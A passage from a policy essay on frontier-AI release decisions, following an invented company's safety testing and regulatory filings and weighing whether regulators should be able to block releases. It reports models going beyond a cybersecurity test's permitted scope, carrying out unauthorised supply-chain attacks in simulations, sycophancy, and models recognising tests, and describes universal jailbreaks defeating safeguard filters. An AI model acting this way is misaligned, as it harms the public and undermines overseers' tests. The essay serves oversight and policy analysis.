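| 49 | 3 August | Approve filter 9 and the updated Model Report; check whether California requires a new transparency report |
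| 56 | 10 August | Last day to give the AI Office the updated Model Report |
| 178 | 10 December | Send the six-month update |
| 180 | 12 December | Close or renew every remaining condition |

August's update may have restarted the six-month period, but Tarn counts from launch to be safe.

Tarn allows eight weeks of outside access because it expects to have to fix something. That is longer than for GPT-5.6, which four private testing organisations started testing on 3 June 2026, 36 days before the date on the system card. Tarn doesn't let any customers use the model early, since that could count as deployment and bring forward the date of the transparency report.

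The record should also include what each outside tester received. OpenAI has given AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal guidance on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. A tester who finds nothing with all of that access provides much stronger evidence than one who finds nothing using only the public product.

### When a late change invalidates a test

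On 18 May, government testers told Tarn they had found a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity requests. Engineers built filter 8 to stop it. Filter 8 also screens biology requests, so Tarn could no longer rely on its earlier biology result of no misses in 600. The tests of the bare weights still counted because they didn't involve the filter.

With 11 days left, a manager suggested a quick check of 100 biology requests. Even with no misses, the upper bound would have been about 3%, three times the limit. Tarn ran 600 new requests instead, and filter 8 missed four. The observed rate of 0.7% was below the limit, but the upper bound was 1.5%, so the filter failed. The engineers found that the filter was skipping part of very long messages. They fixed this in filter 8.1, which missed one of another 600 requests, lowering the upper bound to 0.8%.

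Tarn kept the failed run in its record and its Model Report. If a company repeats a test until it gets a pass, and reports only the pass, a bad filter can pass by luck. A filter that misses exactly 1% of requests has a 1.7% chance of passing Tarn's test in one try, but about a 29% chance of passing at least once in 20 tries.

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to the full system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final set-up because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The final version blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak that OpenAI's other outside testers had found and verified, but OpenAI did not have AISI's confirmation that the updates stopped the universal jailbreak.

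The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the configuration problem was in "the deployed version". If that is right, customers may have been using faulty safeguards, whereas a fault only in AISI's copy would have affected nobody else. If the decision record listed the exact versions, a reviewer could find out which was the case.

Tarn also ran out of time for outside testers to check the new filter properly. It launched on schedule but left the advanced cybersecurity functions off, so defenders have to wait for tools they could use to protect their systems.

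### Three ways to join approval and filing

A company can file with the regulator after it approves a release, make a complete filing a condition of approval, or show the regulator the evidence before approving anything. Little public evidence shows which works best, so the arguments for each are mostly about the incentives it creates.

Filing after approval is the quickest route to launch. Staff may also discuss the evidence more candidly when they aren't drafting for an official at the same time. But people often notice gaps in an argument only when they have to write it out. If they notice one a week after launch, customers already have the model, and everyone involved has a reason to explain the gap away. A late filing can also be delayed further once no launch depends on it, as happened with Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

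Making the filing a condition of approval brings that discovery forward. The Code requires a list of the conditions under which the case for accepting the risk would fail. If staff can't write that list, the assessment isn't finished and the approver shouldn't sign. The delay can be short if staff draft the filing while testing continues. Tarn had planned to approve the model on 8 June and was delayed three days, mostly by the repeated tests.

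A polished document arguing for release can make the decision seem already made. Staff also can't honestly complete a Model Report before the decision, because the report must describe how the company decided to proceed. Tarn therefore splits approval into two steps. The approvers first see the evidence and objections and make a provisional decision. Staff then write up the reasons, and the approvers sign only if the text matches what they decided.

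If regulators see the evidence before approval, they may catch a mistake before it can hurt anyone. This is also the slowest option unless regulators have a deadline, and the AI Office has none for answering a Model Report. If officials took four weeks to review each model, a company that releases a new one every month would spend almost the whole month waiting.

Giving regulators access to the internal record could make a company either more or less candid. Officials who see raw results are harder to mislead with a selective summary. But staff who expect officials to read their notes may stop writing down doubts, or choose tests they think officials will like. Over time, the company could become very good at producing evidence that satisfies the regulator.

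Officials can reduce this problem by asking for data instead of prose. The random samples of test inputs and outputs that the Code requires are harder to tailor than a summary. The Code also lets companies arrange for independent evaluators to send the AI Office details of their own access and resources, so officials don't have to rely on the company's description. Locking the evidence section of the record before anyone drafts a filing would also help, because a reviewer could compare the two and see what the filing left out.

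For most releases, companies should require a complete filing before approval. This catches errors while they are easy to fix, and the company controls how long it takes. Sharing information with officials early is worth the extra time when a model reaches a new level of dangerous ability, because that is when the company has the least experience and a missed error could do the most harm.

### Using one evidence file for several filings

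A company can keep one evidence file that records the version, date, method, result and limits of every test, and draw all its filings from that file. The Code allows a Model Report to refer to information that the AI Office already has. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, also lets an updated report refer to an earlier one for unchanged sections.

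The internal record contains every run of Tarn's biology test, and the Model Report adds the scoring method and random samples. The public transparency report summarises the result and leaves out anything that would help an attacker.

Staff can reuse test results in this way, but they have to write the legal conclusions separately. Suppose a company identifies a realistic scenario in which its model contributes to a biological attack that kills 300 people. That exceeds both California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries and the 100 deaths in METR's example of a risk tier for chemical and biological weapons. But according to Samadi, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A company with a similar definition could truthfully write "no severe risk" in its internal documents, but it could mislead readers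 if it copied that phrase into a California report. OpenAI acknowledges that its internal and legal frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

Other definitions cause similar trouble:

- A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above Europe's threshold and below California's, so a company might owe a Model Report for it and no transparency report.
- The Code's risk assessment generally covers a model's most advanced versions, including those with few or no safeguards. A test of an unprotected version therefore belongs in the Model Report even if no customer will ever use that version.
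- An incident may be reportable in one place only. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in, which California's law did not require OpenAI to report, was reportable under European law but that future incidents may not be.

Tarn keeps a separate sheet for each law, where a named legal reviewer applies that law's definitions to the shared facts. The conclusions may differ from sheet to sheet, and the reviewer explains why.

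Staff should also check the filings against what the company tells customers. A Model Report must include a specification of how the model should behave. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests looking for omissions by comparing the specification with the company's advertisements, its safety framework and the tests in the report. If Tarn advertised an agent that works unsupervised overnight, the specification would need to cover what the agent may do then.

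One drawback of sharing a file is that a single wrong number can spread to every filing. For each result, the file should list the documents that use it, so staff know which ones to correct.

### When an agency's findings contradict the company's

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the best universal jailbreak that the company's automated search had found. The attack succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks at first and on none after OpenAI added safeguards. OpenAI also dealt with everything that the four private testing organisations had reported. AISI, however, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block those specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

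Both accounts can be true, because the 0% result was for one known attack and AISI was predicting attacks that nobody had found yet. An approver who saw only the 0% would have badly overestimated the safeguards. OpenAI included both in its system card. A company should do the same in its decision record and its filings.

When findings seem to conflict, staff should first check whether the two sides tested the same thing. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reports that the model completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* gives two of ten. The same underlying success rate could easily produce either result, so the difference means little for the model's ability. But if both figures describe the same ten attempts, somebody counted or scored them differently, and a reviewer should find out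 why.

If the conflict remains, the company and the agency should repeat the test together on the same version. Until they have done so, the approver should use the more worrying result to estimate residual risk. The joint test needs a deadline because this rule can't be permanent. Agencies also make mistakes, and more testers produce more false alarms. If ten independent testers each have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, there is a 40% chance that at least one will.

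The approver may still reject the agency's finding after the joint test, but should explain why in writing and let the agency attach a reply. The public filings should mention the disagreement as far as security allows. Leaving it out could make the company's safety claims misleading, and California's SB 53 prohibits misleading claims about catastrophic risk. If the agency can't share classified evidence, the record can still show who received the warning, when, and what the company did about it.

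Some findings arrive after launch. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August 2026 that models had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test, and two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on general release. On 28 September, weeks after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which target software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The approver should reopen the part of the decision that relied on the company's claims about how the model behaves, because a simulation result bears on those claims even if it doesn't prove that customers have come to harm.

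Tarn faced such a finding on 20 July. Its own testers had found no universal jailbreak of filter 8.1, but government testers now had one. The two teams ran it together the next day, and it worked on 70 of Tarn's 100 standard requests. This exceeded the decision record's limit of half, so the approval for cybersecurity use ended. Tarn kept the model available for other work and sent cybersecurity requests to an older, weaker model until the approvers accepted filter 9 on 3 August. The jailbreak never affected the advanced functions, because Tarn had not yet switched them on.

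## Should a regulator be able to block a release?

Tarn, the invented company, decided for itself how to respond when government testers broke its filter. Real developers in the European Union and the United States have much the same freedom. Pressure to change this grew in 2026. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for mandatory vetting of the most powerful models and for keeping any that fail from the public. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in their country's AI rules, including the absence of safety evidence before release and the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment.

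The MPs were right to list those two gaps separately. If a regulator has only the power to stop a release, developers can launch when they like, and the regulator intervenes if it sees a problem. Several common arguments for prior approval support only this power to stop a release.

### The case for approval

The first argument for letting a regulator block a release is that some harms can't be reversed. A developer can't recall published weights, and no fine would undo a biological attack. The committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more and more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards. But many bad releases can be reversed. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update three days after finishing the release. Irreversibility therefore supports requiring prior approval for some releases but not for every new chatbot.

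Developers also have a conflict of interest. A company earns the revenue from a launch, while most of the people a disaster would hurt are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told MPs in October that they had left over safety concerns, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Companies do sometimes withhold or delay their own models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can see those cases, but they can't see how often a company released a model it should have withheld.

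The committee also argues, on grounds of legitimacy, that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) instead emphasises making those best able to prevent harm responsible for preventing it, which for a frontier model usually means the developer. The two positions are compatible if the state sets the acceptable level of risk and the developer has to show that its model meets it.

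Supporters also distrust voluntary access. In 2024, Computer Weekly described MPs' concern over reports that Britain's institute could not test some models before release, although developers had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. In September 2026, the US government asked US developers to stop sharing new models with the institute, which showed that a foreign government can also interrupt access. A statutory right of access would solve much of this problem without giving a regulator the power to block releases. But it would not settle what happens when officials and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action in that situation.

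Finally, governments already block releases, but without settled rules. Sexton's main example is the Fable 5 directive. Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but received a very different response, and that customers can learn nothing about safety from a decision that depends on a company's relationship with the White House. On this view, a statute would limit a veto that the government already has.

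Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Grounding the process in technical facts is hard. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so legislators or the regulator would have to decide how much resistance is enough.

### The case against

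Critics doubt that a regulator could judge the evidence. Sexton puts the budget of the US testing agency, CAISI, at $15 million (ABC News reported $10 million) and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. More money alone won't produce agreed tests. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard scholar of drug regulation, and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, no one can assign reliable probabilities to the harms, and many companies share responsibility for what a model does.

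In a House of Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker compared AI with nuclear technology but said AI innovation is happening in private companies, not government laboratories. A new regulator would therefore have to hire many of its experts from the companies it supervises.

The best reply is that a regulator can work without a perfect test by requiring the developer to make a safety case and refusing approval when the argument fails. METR did this informally when it rejected Anthropic's reasoning about automated research. Application fees could pay for reviewers, as they have in US drug regulation since 1992. The reply is weaker when a model can recognise tests, because the company and the regulator may then both be unable to tell how reliable the evidence is.

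Delay also causes harm. Sexton concedes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, can take years or even decades, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. A similar delay could deprive defenders of a model that finds security flaws.

In an invented example, a regulator reviews 100 models that their developers have already approved, one of which is seriously dangerous. The regulator has a 70% chance of catching it, but wrongly holds back 10% of the other 99 for a month. On average, it delays about 14 safe models for every dangerous one it stops. If each delay costs $200 million, requiring approval is worthwhile only if a dangerous release would do more than about $2.8 billion of damage. A pandemic would do far more damage than that, but most cyberattacks would do less. Requiring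 approval only for models that could cause the worst harms would therefore make it more likely to be worthwhile. Sexton would also let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model first, which reduces the cost of waiting.

Requiring approval could also protect large companies from competition. If an application costs $5 million, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 5% for one with revenue of $100 million. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that attempts to restrict who can have powerful AI concentrate it in a few companies and leave society more fragile, and that governments should focus on strengthening the defences of likely targets.

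Revenue thresholds can spare most small developers, though not a small company with a dangerous model. Stan reports that smaller developers have mostly not seen the secret US review framework, so it already favours large companies. Strengthening defences is worthwhile under any system, but it takes time, and a model can be released before hospitals have fixed their software.

Another danger is false assurance. Customers may treat an approved model as safe, and a developer may use the approval as a defence in court. Sexton replies that a decision to clear a model is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and wants oversight to continue after launch. Legislators would also have to decide how approval affects liability. In 2008, the US Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review, but a year later it allowed a patient to sue over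 the warnings on an approved drug. An AI law could follow the drug decision and leave the developer liable.

### Britain and the fear of losing access

The remaining objection has mattered most in Britain, where nearly all frontier models come from abroad. On 6 December 2026, business secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that Britain might legislate and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". Reynolds thinks legally requiring independent testing before release would be counter-productive (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). Officials also fear that the AI Security Institute (AISI) could lose its early access to US models if Britain created a new regulator.

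Ministers have changed their tone. Asked in July 2025 about mandatory testing before deployment, Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, promised AI legislation but did not specifically promise such testing. Another minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote in April that, for almost all AI systems, regulation should apply where people use them. Under that approach, the health regulator would oversee a hospital's AI tool, for example. Reynolds has also defended it, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). In a letter to the committee in September, Narayan (2026) still kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

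The government does not appear to have published a formal reply to the committee's November report. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs part of a letter in which AISI warned that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote that Burnham had picked up many of the report's principles. A week later, Reynolds ruled out one of the more obvious ways to act on those principles.

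According to Constantin, Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU's experience gives some support to both sides. Most leading developers accept its rules and still sell there, but Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. A British approval law would be stricter than the EU's rules, which don't require prior approval, and would cover a market of about 70 million people rather than 450 million, so Reynolds's fear is reasonable.

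The argument is less convincing when applied to every kind of law. Britain's early access was already vulnerable without a law, as Washington's request in September showed. A duty to give AISI a model when it goes on sale in Britain would burden developers much less than having to wait for permission, and would be much less likely to drive them away.

### Medicines, aircraft and Chinese chatbots

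Three existing approval systems offer some evidence about how a regulator's veto works in practice.

| | New medicines in the US | Airliners in the US | Public generative AI services in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is tested? | Safety and effectiveness, in the laboratory and then in people | The design's compliance with detailed safety standards | Training data, answers and refusals |
| Who decides? | The FDA | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with many checks delegated to the manufacturer | The Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices |
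| How long does it take? | Years of trials, then usually 8 to 12 months of review | About five years for the Boeing 737 MAX | Usually several months |
| Where does the likeness to AI fail? | A drug stays the same, and nobody attacks its safeguards | Standards draw on decades of accident investigations | The tests concentrate on content, not severe dangers |

Drug trials work because a few thousand patients can represent the millions who will take the medicine, but no sample of test prompts can represent future attackers. A drug's harms also fall mainly on the patients who hope to benefit from it, so reviewers can weigh harm against benefit for the same people. With AI, the benefit may go to a programmer and the harm to somebody who has never used the model. The part of drug regulation that transfers best to AI is the requirement that the company bear the burden of proof.

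Aviation shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies on the company it supervises. The FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees check much of a design on its behalf, because it could never employ enough specialists itself. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing changed a flight-control program called MCAS so that it could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the tail's stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS when those staff were setting pilot training requirements. Faulty sensor readings triggered the program on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

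Boeing was still changing the aircraft during the approval process, much as engineers may replace a filter after outside testers have examined it. Delegation was one failure, and another was that the FAA didn't use its power to ground the 737 MAX after the first crash. It estimated then that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

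US proposals for AI could repeat the problem of delegation. Two draft laws, the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act, would rely on private auditors called Independent Verification Organizations, which would be licensed by the government but paid by the developers. Sexton warns that badly designed auditors could become rubber stamps. If the regulator assigned an auditor to each company and collected the fee itself, auditors would have less incentive to please the companies they audit.

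China's system is the only one of the three that already applies to general-purpose AI. Since August 2023, providers whose publicly available services could influence opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. This is officially a filing, but in practice it works much like a licence. A technical standard from February 2024 sets the pass marks. At least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a list of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a list it should answer. The 5% limit is a good idea because it stops developers from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

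By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process, so a state can review AI services in large numbers. But the standard's first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", which gives critics a plain example of a government using release approval to control speech. A service could also give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, which would be far too lenient for instructions on making a biological weapon. And because the system regulates services offered to the public in China, it doesn't clearly cover a company that only publishes a model's weights, the kind of release that is hardest to reverse.

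### Between approval and no control

Giving a regulator the power to stop a model, instead of requiring its approval before every release, avoids a queue. The European Commission already has a version of this power. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the US Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that nobody has to decide before launch whether to block the model. The regulator may also hesitate once customers depend on a product, as the FAA did. A developer that is about to publish the weights could also do so before the 72 hours are up.

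Under a fixed waiting period, the regulator reviews a model before release but has limited time. The developer files its evidence and may release the model after, say, 30 days unless the regulator objects. US drug law worked this way from 1938 to 1962, allowing a new drug to go on sale 60 days after the application unless the FDA intervened. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and the company withdrew its application in 1962. Congress then barred the sale of any new drug until the FDA had approved it.

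Kelsey's case supports a waiting period but also shows its weakness, since a less persistent reviewer could have let the 60 days run out. Deadlines may also encourage hasty approvals. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA staff disputed their data.

For AI, 30 days would be a substantial delay. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about 75 days apart, so the wait would take up 40% of that interval unless it overlapped with testing. The rules would also have to cover late changes. Restarting the wait for every new filter would give engineers a reason to leave a weak one in place, but never restarting it could let a company release a different system from the one officials approved. A sensible rule would restart the wait when a change makes the model more capable,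 and allow a few extra days when a change only strengthens its safeguards. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a government witness cautioned that static forms of regulation may not suit AI. That is a reason to leave these details to a regulator that can revise them.

Legislators could instead require prior approval only for the most dangerous models or for the release of weights. The British committee wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. A regulator with a few dozen experts could thoroughly review several such cases a year. For most hosted models, the power to stop a deployment would be enough, because the developer can still withdraw the model. Whether a model needs approval should depend partly on its capability, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below California's computing threshold.

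Letting a regulator block releases puts the heaviest burden on open-weight developers, whose models researchers and small companies rely on. It is also least effective across borders. A British regulator could stop a company in Britain from publishing weights, but it couldn't stop people there from downloading a copy published elsewhere. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails, but needs support from the United States and China.
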